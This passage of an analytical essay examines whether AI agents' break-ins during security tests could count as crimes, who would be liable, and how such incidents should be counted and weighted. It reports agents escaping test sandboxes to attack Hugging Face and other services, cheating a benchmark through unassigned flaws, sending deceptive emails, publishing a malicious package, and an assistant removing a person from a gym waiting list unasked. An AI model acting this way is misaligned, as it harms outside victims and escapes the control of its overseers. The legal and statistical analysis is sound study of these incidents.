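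seldo adds a warning from May, when OpenAI employees were among the 16 authors of the paper introducing ExploitGym, the benchmark in the July test. GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because it had won the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned ones. With OpenAI's normal filters on, the system blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and no exploit attempt got through. The second result is awkward for a company that then ran the test with safeguards reduced. The first is a weaker warning than it sounds. An agent that finds a different flaw in the test software is still attacking the test software, and is a long way from breaking into another company.

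The usual defence compares the incidents to car safety tests. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that removing the brakes for a crash test doesn't make the crash a crime. OpenAI had also tried to keep its agents contained. The analogy works for the decision to run the test, but less well for the decision to resume after 4 July, because the agents had already escaped containment once by then.

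Accounts differ on whether anyone knew that the agents had internet access in the tests at Irregular. OpenAI described the open connection as a misconfiguration. But a source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests more realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If that is true, somebody knew that agents with reduced safeguards could reach real websites. That knowledge would make a charge of recklessness easier to argue, but wouldn't show that anyone wanted the agents to break in.

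Repetition would probably make a difference at some point, because courts sometimes treat people as intending a result they knew was virtually certain to follow from their actions. A developer that reran the same test unchanged after its agents had attacked outsiders every previous time would be close to that point. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was that certain in July.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

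All of this assumes that the guilty mind must belong to a person. In July, Above the Law considered whether it could belong to the models instead. They were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face, and some scholars argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. On that view, the models' own purpose might be enough to count as a guilty mind.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit made this much harder to argue, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products on Amazon when a user asks. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have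 let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the judge thought that Amazon would probably win, because customers' permission to use their accounts did not replace Amazon's permission. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read this to mean a person. The Assistant, they wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

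Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the case continues in the lower court. According to ZwillGen, the judges did not consider whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

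The point for the gym bookings is the only one of the 17 that stems from a private user's request, which makes it the closest to the Perplexity case. If an American court applied the same reasoning, it would find that the user accessed the gym's system, and the point would move from Anthropic to the user. But the gym case is Australian, and the ruling is not binding in Australia. The ruling also does not settle whether a user intends access that an agent decided on by itself.

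Under the ruling, if an agent is a tool, its own purposes cannot supply the intent in the Hugging Face incident, however clearly it wrote them down. The ruling leaves open the theory that OpenAI itself did the accessing. OpenAI chose the task, launched the agents and ran them on its own machines, with no customer or user's browser between it and the victim. Cooley notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one that communicates more directly with a website, could lead to a different result. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, also concludes that a person did the accessing when agents escaped from tests, but says it is hard to work out which person.

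The court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing a system. That test is hard to apply to an escaped agent, because OpenAI had complete control over whether the agents ran but very little over what they did once they were running. The court gave no indication of which kind of control would count. Even if a later court decided that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face, it would still have to decide whether the company had done so intentionally.

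### "Criminal in substance"

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who researches AI liability, concludes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that no existing offence squarely fits the OpenAI agents' conduct. Slabe calls the conduct criminal in substance but "unreachable in law". A human who did the same things would have committed a series of offences, but the law does not recognise an AI as a person or as having a state of mind. Slabe proposes a new offence for companies that fail to prevent such harm.

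This is persuasive about the gap, but "criminal in substance" is too strong if it applies to every incident in the table. The guilty mind is part of the substance of most crimes. Taking someone else's suitcase by mistake, for example, is not theft. The phrase fits the Hugging Face attack best, because notes like the agents' admissions would be strong evidence of a guilty mind if a human suspect had written them. It fits much less well for the models that believed they were still inside an exercise, since a human with the same belief might be innocent.

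Slabe's "unreachable" is also a prediction. Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, and *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which came out the next day, didn't decide that question. A prosecutor could still test the theories about recklessness and wilful blindness, or find emails showing that someone at a developer knew far more than the public does. On the public evidence, such a case would probably fail to prove intentional access, but new evidence could change that.

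### Using the word before a court has ruled

Until a court has ruled, "felony" can still properly describe conduct that would be a felony if a person had done it with the required state of mind. Anyone using the word this way should name the law, the act and the condition that makes the offence a felony. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets this definition, the Modal customer's sandbox is a doubtful case, and GPT-5.6 Sol's exposed server does not meet it. The comparison also has to specify what the hypothetical person believes, because the result for Opus 4.7 depends on it.

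OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Model Kimi Escaped Its Cybersecurity Testing Environment, Researchers Say* says the name Felony Bench refers to crimes that the models may be committing, "at least theoretically speaking". That description is reasonable for the American cases. The word "felony" would be wrong for the British tests even after a conviction under the Computer Misuse Act, because Parliament abolished felonies in English law in 1967.

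## Whose crime would it be?

Even if a prosecutor could show that one of these break-ins met every other element of an offence, there would still have to be a defendant. A company cannot act or intend anything by itself, so the law uses attribution rules to determine whose act or state of mind counts as the company's. Judges and legislators designed these rules for human staff, and each fails at some point when an AI agent carried out the act.

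### How a company commits a crime

American federal courts use *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, traces the rule to *New York Central v. United States* (1909). In that case, a railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The railroad argued that one employee's acts could not make a corporation a criminal, but the Supreme Court held that corporations act only through the people who work for them.

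Under this rule, even a junior employee's crime is enough, but an employee must have committed one. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' actions cannot substitute for an employee's crime because, as Slabe points out, an AI is not an employee and has no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

Sometimes no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. A federal appeals court approved the instruction. Other judges have been wary of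 the idea because a company could "know" something that nobody in it had realised. In *United States v. SAIC* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a verdict because the trial judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge in this way.

Combining what different OpenAI staff knew would help a prosecutor a little in the Hugging Face case, because it would bring together the warnings they had in June and July. But the missing element is intention, and combining their knowledge would not supply it if no employee intended the break-in.

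English courts traditionally looked for the guilty mind among the people at the very top of a company, its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a store manager had failed to notice that his shop was charging more for washing powder than its posters promised. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud. A company can now be guilty of such a crime if a senior manager, meaning someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, commits it while acting within their authority. By August 2026, Slabe was describing this as the general English position. It is still narrower than the American rule. An AI agent is certainly not a senior manager, and an engineer who launches a test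 run probably isn't one either.

The 2023 Act also contains an offence that depends much less on what managers knew. Under section 199, a large organisation is guilty if an associated person, such as an employee or subsidiary, commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence only if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain has similar offences for bribery and tax evasion. The section 199 offence is much closer to what people blame AI companies for, which is carelessness rather than malice. But the prosecution must still prove that a person committed the underlying fraud, and software is not a person, nor is breaking into a computer necessarily fraud.

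### Proposed repairs

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, wants to keep *respondeat superior* and extend it to AI. As Slabe summarises the proposal, a firm would answer for an AI's acts as it does for an employee's, provided it controls the AI and gains from those acts. Courts would infer the firm's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

Slabe has three objections. The rule ignores precautions, so a firm with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. Patterns of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. And prosecutors would still have to show that an AI's behaviour meets the elements of a crime, which were written for people. The first objection applies equally to human employees, and American courts have accepted for over a century that a firm can be guilty despite its precautions. The difficulty of proof is more serious, because METR's investigators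 had to delegate most of their analysis to agents running on one of the models involved.

Just Security also expects courts to ask whether an AI acted within the scope of its "employment" and to benefit the company. The benefit may be hard to show, because the agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test. An employee who burgled another firm to cheat on a company exam would not be acting to benefit the employer. A prosecutor could answer that the agents were still trying to complete the task OpenAI had given them.

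Slabe would create a new offence modelled on section 199. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, whatever the system knew or intended, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have to justify resuming its tests on 7 July, which seems the right decision to examine. American law already has something similar for banks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

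It is hard to decide what "reasonable" means when the field has no settled standards. AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in tests like its own. A court could treat that as evidence that AISI had behaved reasonably, or that everyone had been careless. The wording would also cover only developers. AISI could not be guilty, because it developed neither of the models that misbehaved in its tests, and a business that recklessly ran somebody else's model could not be guilty either.

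*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes dropping the precautions defence. Whoever deploys a model would be criminally liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would therefore be guilty of hacking Hugging Face if its agents met the elements of the crime. Google would be responsible for the actions of Kimi, a Chinese model, if it ran Kimi on its own hardware. A good reason for such a rule, given by one commenter, is that if only negligent companies are liable, a company has an incentive not to look for evidence that its models are dangerous.

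Another commenter compares the proposal to a dog bite case, arguing that the owner should pay the medical bills but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. American courts do sometimes convict dog owners. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller*, in which a California jury convicted a woman of involuntary manslaughter and other crimes after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. Because the case against her was based on her own disregard of the danger, it supports liability for fault but gives little support to the no-fault version of the proposal.

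Slabe is sympathetic to no-fault liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims, but also rejects it in criminal law. The Supreme Court has mostly confined crimes without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. This objection is especially important for a crime count, because if careful and careless companies are equally guilty, the number of crimes is a poor measure of how a company behaved.

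"Whoever deploys the model" is also ambiguous. In the gym case, a private user deployed an agent program called OpenClaw, which sent its requests to Anthropic's Claude service, where Anthropic was running the model.

### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make a company's knowledge measurable. On this account, a company knows a fact if it can find the fact quickly and reliably, using its staff, databases and AI tools. Each way of searching gets a score between 0 and 1:

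score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The reference time is a benchmark for how long a search may reasonably take in the circumstances. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available search, and the company "knows" the fact if that score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal standard.

Whether Anthropic counts as having known about its three break-ins before its review depends heavily on the settings. The company found them within about a day of starting to look. Suppose the search had an error rate of 5% and the threshold was 0.7. With a reference time of one day, the score is 0.95 ÷ 2, or about 0.48, so Anthropic counts as not having known before the review. With a reference time of a week, the score is about 0.83, so it counts as having known since such a search first became possible. The facts give no reason to prefer one reference time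 over the other.

The formula measures what a company could have known, whereas most serious crimes require that someone was actually aware of something. Under the formula, a company that buys a better search tool immediately counts as knowing more, so it could become guiltier without anyone doing anything wrong. The measure would be more useful as evidence of wilful blindness. If a company suspected a problem and refused to run a fast, cheap and reliable check, a prosecutor could use the numbers to show how easily it could have found out.

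### Executives, employees and users

American law sometimes convicts executives for offences they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain that had rats in one of its warehouses. Park knew that inspectors had found a problem, and he had left it to subordinates, but the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew. Slabe explains that an officer in this position has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

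These cases would not make an AI executive liable under the hacking laws, because both concerned a food and drug statute whose basic offence does not require a guilty mind. Congress could write a similar statute for AI, but a court could not simply apply the *Park* rule to an offence that requires intentional access.

When machines act by themselves, prosecutors have sometimes charged lower-ranking employees. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to Just Security. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. If the same thing happened with an AI agent, a count of convictions would show one for the employee and none for the company.

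Employees also commit crimes against their employers. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of OpenAI's technology. This is only a charge, and even a conviction would not belong in OpenAI's score, because OpenAI was the alleged victim and the engineer was not acting for its benefit. A search of court records for "OpenAI" and "charged" would still find the case.

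Users' crimes are harder to classify, because the developer supplied something that helped. Under American law, a company is generally an accomplice only if it assists the crime and intends it to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. In one, staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had rewritten prostitution adverts to hide what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The charges required an intent similar to an accomplice's, though they did not technically rely on accomplice liability.

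FedEx, by contrast, shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after several warnings from the authorities. It gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, ruling that a company does not become an accomplice merely by providing an ordinary service that bad people also use.

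The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is much more like FedEx than Backpage. It knows, as a phone company does, that some users will commit fraud with its product. It would be more like Backpage if its staff taught fraudsters how to get around the filters, or if it built a product mainly for them. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that developers of "neutral tools" with no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. The official was discussing cryptocurrency software, but added that the law was technology neutral.

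A measure of company conduct should therefore count offences that the law attributes to the company itself and users' crimes that the company deliberately assisted. If a failure-to-prevent offence for AI ever comes into force, convictions for it would be especially informative, because the trials would focus mainly on the company's precautions. An executive's conviction should count if it rests on how they ran the business, but an employee's crime against the company should not. Users' crimes should also be excluded if the company only provided its normal service, although a separate count of them could show where people are misusing its products.

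This leaves out most of what Felony Bench counts. Harmful acts by agents are worth recording, but no court has yet ruled that they are the company's crimes. They should be listed in a separate column, and someone has to decide whose name goes beside each act.

### Recounting the table by operator

Felony Bench credits the 17 points in its August table to the developer of the model. The obvious alternative is to credit the operator, meaning whoever was running the model. The operator is fairly clear for 12 of the points. OpenAI described the test behind the Hugging Face attack, which accounts for five points, as an internal evaluation. AISI ran the tests behind six more. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the operator in the gym case, which accounts for one point, as an Australian man called Andrew.

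The other five come from tests involving the contractor Irregular. OpenAI wrote that Irregular was running the test in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website, so that point can go to Irregular. Anthropic's three are less clear, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and had the records of the runs, but Irregular supplied the environment. Meta's is similar, since Mann's sources said that Meta worked on the testing with Irregular. The table shows the results if these four shared points are credited to the developers, and if they are credited to Irregular instead.

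| Organisation or person | By developer | By operator, shared points to the developer | By operator, shared points to Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irregular | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A private user | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same facts can give Anthropic a score of 8, 3 or 0. The shared points could go to Irregular because its staff made the mistakes closest to the harm. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers missed the overlap with a real domain name and that internet access was unintentionally available. But a score of 0 would be too generous to Anthropic, which chose the contractor, wrongly told its model that there was no internet access, and did not notice the earliest break-in for about three months. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility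 were ours alone".

A count by operator would also assign Google's three later break-ins to Irregular, because the contractor was running that test, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google would stay at 0, and Irregular would rise to 4 or 8. Even 8 may be too low, because the contractor has never said how many incidents there were, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

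Counting by operator puts AISI, which is not a company, at the top of a ranking of AI companies. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes it as part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and British government departments are generally immune from prosecution. Including AISI would at least keep six real events in the ranking and record that a government body had turned off the models' filters and given them internet access.

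The gym case shows that operators aren't necessarily to blame either. According to Paganini, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked his assistant to get him in. He did not ask it to hack the booking software or to remove the person ahead of him. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, also wrote that the user had not explicitly approved the action. It would be absurd to give Andrew a felony point for this.

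Counting by operator also discards useful evidence about the models. AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same pair of simulated networks. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one (3%). AISI operated both models, so its decisions alone cannot easily explain the gap. The comparison is rough, because some runs had faulty instructions and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's model was more prone to this behavior than OpenAI's, and assigning all six points to AISI would hide that difference.

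One response is to divide each point among everyone who contributed. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that people make deliberate choices at every stage of an AI system's life, from setting its training objective to supervising it after release, and that courts should apportion responsibility accordingly. This is sensible for civil damages, which a court can divide, but Hilbert lists the size of each contributor's share as an unsettled question. Giving Anthropic 0.4 of a felony and AISI 0.6 would therefore be false precision. It would be better to publish both the developer and the operator for each incident, with a note on who configured the safeguards and internet access.

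Some later incidents would count as the developer's under either rule if, as seems likely, the developer was running the agents itself. Willison lists an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and activity by OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites. He also quotes a report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

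## How many crimes is one break-in?

Even after people agree on who was responsible for an incident, they have to decide how many crimes to count it as. That depends on the unit of count, which could be an act, a victim, an episode, a charge or a conviction.

The attack on Hugging Face was one episode, with five victims if Hugging Face and the four other services each count as one. About 700 agents took part, so it also had about 700 offenders, if software can be an offender. The acts number in the thousands, but the exact figure depends on what counts as a separate act in the logs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions, and that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

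Felpix gave the episode five points, which suggests a count by victim. But Felony Bench doesn't always count that way. It gave Claude Mythos 5 four points in the British tests, one for each kind of act: using credentials for the code-sharing site GitHub without permission, attacking a software supply chain, sending deceptive emails, and exposing a malicious server to the internet. The gym row is worth one point, regardless of how many people lost their places in a class.

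### How police count

Police already have rules for counting crimes. Under the Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025), police in England and Wales generally record one crime per victim. If the same offender or group commits several crimes against one victim, and the victim reports them all at once, police record a single crime (the "finished incident rule"). If those crimes are of different types, police record only the most serious (the "principal crime rule").

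If the Hugging Face attack had happened in England, the 700 agents would probably count as one group, so everything they did to Hugging Face would be one crime. The holders of the four other accounts would add one crime each, for a total of five, which matches Felpix's score. Counting the owners of the five datasets that the agents accessed could raise the total to ten.

The total also depends on when the victim calls the police. If the offending resumes after the police hear about it, they record a new crime. In an example from the Home Office (2023), a company reports one attack on its website, then another two days later, then three more together after two weeks. Police record three crimes for the five attacks. If Hugging Face had called the police on the second day and the agents had carried on, the same intrusion would have counted as two crimes.

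Hacking has its own counting rules, which the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* describes as complex. Under the 2023 edition of the rules, which the Home Office has since updated, breaking into servers is one crime for each physical server affected. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's "workers" and took over at least one server, but several workers can share a physical server. The intrusion at Hugging Face alone could therefore be anything from one crime to more than 40.

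Malicious software has a separate counting rule. When police identify the person who released it, they record one crime for each distinct program, plus one for each victim who has reported an infection. The package that Mythos 5 published would count as one crime if nobody reported an infection, and as 16 if the 15 systems that ran it had different owners who all reported it.

Under the Home Office rules, police must also record a crime when the offender lacks the mental capacity to form criminal intent, or is under ten. English crime statistics mostly measure what happened to victims, so they are closer to Felpix's approach than a criminal court would be. But the Home Office wrote these rules for human offenders, and it is unclear whether they could cover an agent when no person committed the offence.

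### The FBI's two systems

For decades, American police sent the FBI monthly totals through its Summary Reporting System. Under the system's "hierarchy rule", they counted only the most serious offence in an incident. If an incident included an aggravated assault and a burglary, the Congressional Research Service explains, police reported only the assault. The system counted reported offences for only a short list of traditional crimes, such as murder, burglary and theft. Hacking was not on the list, so the Hugging Face attack would have added nothing to the totals, or one offence if police had treated the copying of data as theft.

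The FBI replaced that system with the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) on 1 January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*. The FBI's *NIBRS User Manual* (2025) defines an incident as one or more offences committed by the same offender, or by a group acting in concert, at the same time and place. Police can list up to ten offences per incident. Hacking has its own code and counts once for each "distinct operation".

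"Same time and place" is a loose requirement. In one of the manual's examples, a bank's programmer embezzles $70,000 over 18 months, and police report a single incident. Four and a half days at Hugging Face would easily meet it. "In concert" is harder to judge. If two people rob a bar and one commits another crime there without the other's knowledge or help, police report two incidents. The agents planned on a shared message board, which points to one incident, but the break-ins at the other four services could be separate operations or steps in the main one. Under NIBRS, the break-ins would therefore probably count as one incident with one to five hacking offences.

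A new counting rule can change crime figures even when the amount of crime stays the same. In *Effects of NIBRS2019* (2023), the FBI explained that apparent increases after police forces switched to NIBRS came largely from crimes that the hierarchy rule had left out. Some figures fell instead. Breaking into several units at a storage facility counted as several burglaries under the old system, but as only one under NIBRS.

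For ordinary crime, the effect may be small. The Congressional Research Service reviewed multiple studies of the transition and reported that none had found significant changes in crime rates. This is weak evidence that the effect would also be small for AI incidents, because a single one can involve hundreds of agents and thousands of actions.

### How prosecutors count

American courts count offences by the "unit of prosecution", the conduct that the legislature meant to punish as one offence. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), a man had broken a law against transporting women across state lines for prostitution by taking two women on one trip. Prosecutors treated this as two offences, but the Supreme Court allowed only one because Congress had not clearly said that transporting each woman was a separate offence.

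The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers to access to "a protected computer". A prosecutor could argue that access to each computer at Hugging Face was a separate offence, and a defence lawyer could answer that the intrusion was continuous and therefore a single offence.

Prosecutors also often bring fewer charges than they could. Robert Morris faced a single count for his worm, although it had infected many computers. The Home Office describes a case of 100 investment frauds in which prosecutors bring ten "specimen" charges to represent them all. Police statistics show 100 crimes in that case, while a count of charges shows ten.

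| Unit or rule | Count for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 1 |
| Victims, with one for each of the four other services | 5 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
| Recorded acts | More than 17,000 |
| Home Office, general rule | 5, or up to 10 with the dataset owners |
| Home Office, 2023 rule for servers | From 1 to more than 40 at Hugging Face alone |
| FBI, hierarchy rule | 0 or 1 |
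| FBI, incident-based system | 1 incident, probably with 1 to 5 offences |
| Charges | Up to the prosecutor and the court; none known so far |

Agents and acts are poor units for comparing companies. If OpenAI had launched a tenth as many agents and each had worked ten times as long, the harm might have been the same with far fewer "offenders". Counting episodes and victims is more useful because it shows how often something went wrong and how far it spread. A careful comparison would include both counts and define them the same way for every company.

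### A gym class and a company's servers

A plain count also gives small and large harms the same weight, so a lost place in a gym class counts as much as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Criminologists have tried to fix this problem with weights. The best-known method in Britain is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud set out in 2016. It weights each offence by the number of days in prison that a judge would take as a starting point under the national sentencing guidelines:

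total harm = sum of (number of offences × starting-point sentence in days)

If one company commits five offences with starting points of ten days each, and another commits one with a starting point of two years, the first has more crimes but a total of 50 days, against 730 for the second.

The first version of the index covered around 700 offences, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* Its designers did not base the weights on the average sentences offenders actually received, because these depend heavily on an offender's previous record. They wanted weights that had some democratic legitimacy and were reliable and cheap to use, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*.

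Criminal sentences are a poor guide to the harm of AI incidents, mainly because no court has sentenced anyone for a break-in that an AI agent carried out on its own. The Crime Harm Index had a similar problem when non-fatal strangulation became a separate offence. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Crime Harm Index?*, the offence still had no sentencing guideline in May 2023, only a maximum of five years in prison. Legislatures set maximums for the worst cases they can imagine, so a maximum is a poor measure of a typical case.

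Sentences reflect the offender's blame as well as the harm done, and blame is what is in dispute here. A company also can't go to prison. And sentences change over time. The Sentencing Academy's *Measuring Sentence Inflation* cites research showing that sentences in England and Wales became significantly more severe over two decades, although more serious cases could explain some of the increase. Weights updated to match current sentences could make a break-in in 2026 look worse than an identical one in 2006.

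AI researchers haven't solved the problem either. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

Even experts' severity ratings depend on what worries them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three break-ins and the British tests at the same level of its scale for loss of control over AI. It calls the British case the most concerning because an agent combined deception with technical skill. That is a reasonable view of the danger, but the British case did much less actual harm than the Hugging Face attack.

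For now, it would be better to record the harm directly: how many people and systems an incident affected, what data the agents took, how long the repairs lasted and what they cost. American prosecutors already have to establish some of this to show a $5,000 loss. Readers who care more about stolen data than repair bills could then apply their own weights.

### Crimes per hour

Dividing the count by exposure, such as the hours that agents work, gives a rate, which can reverse the ranking of companies. If company A's agents cause 8 incidents in 100 million hours of work and company B's agents cause 1 incident in 5 million hours, company B has the higher rate despite having fewer incidents.

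| Invented company | Incidents | Agent-hours | Incidents per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 million | 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08 |
| B | 1 | 5 million | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

Company A has eight times as many incidents, but company B's agents cause them two and a half times as often.

No developer appears to publish the total hours its agents work. Anthropic has come closest to publishing a usable figure, reporting six affected runs among the 141,006 security-test runs it reviewed, or about 4 in every 100,000. AISI reported 10 affected runs out of 122, or about 8 in every 100. For OpenAI, METR gives only "tens of thousands" of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, so the share could be anywhere from under 1% to 7%. Meta has said too little about its incident for outsiders to calculate a rate.

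The rate in AISI's tests is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two sets of tests are too different for this ratio to measure carelessness. AISI gave every agent internet access and a whole network to attack. Anthropic's total covers a much larger and probably more varied set of tests, and an hour spent summarising emails is much less likely to lead to a break-in than an hour spent hacking with the safeguards off. Since 16 of the 17 points on Felony Bench come from security tests, the most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the agents could reach the internet, with separate figures for long and short runs.

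Yu and colleagues similarly recommend combining a model's failure rate on a benchmark with an estimate of how often the tested situation arises in real use. In their calculations, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in the risk they posed after release.

### How much could be luck?

Even if every company had published its exposure and the figures were equal, the difference between Anthropic's 8 and Google's 0 could still be partly due to chance, just as a town can have two house fires one year and six the next without anyone becoming more careless.

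Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a company averages λ incidents per period, its chance of having none is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. A company whose agents cause an average of 3.7 incidents per period would therefore still have none in about 2.5% of periods, or one period in 40.

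A 95% interval reverses this reasoning. It is the range of averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For a count of 8, the bottom of the range is the average at which 8 or more incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. The top is the average at which 8 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

| Observed count | 95% interval for the underlying average |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
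| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

These intervals are wide. Meta's 1 is compatible with an average below one incident in 30 periods or above five in each.

A simple way to compare 8 with 0 is to assume that the two companies have equal exposure and are equally prone to incidents. Each of the eight incidents is then like a coin toss, as likely to land on one company as on the other. The chance that all eight land on Anthropic is ½⁸, or 1 in 256. The chance that all eight land on the same company is twice that, or about 0.008.

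The two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the companies were really the same, is 0.008. That is well below 0.05, the threshold researchers often use for evidence of a real difference. The p-value overstates the evidence a little, because picking the highest and lowest of five companies after seeing the scores makes a large gap more likely.

### Seventeen points from four causes

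The coin-toss calculation fails if the incidents are not independent. If one bad batch of chicken makes eight diners ill, an inspector would count one failure by the kitchen, not eight. The Felony Bench scores have the same problem, which statisticians call clustering.

| Source of the points | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tests in Irregular's environments | 3 | 1 | 1 |
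| AISI's tests | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gym bookings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If each company gets one point for each group it appears in, Anthropic and OpenAI have 3 each, Meta has 1, and Google still has 0. Two identical companies would split three points 3 to 0 a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), the same chance as three coin tosses all landing on the same side.

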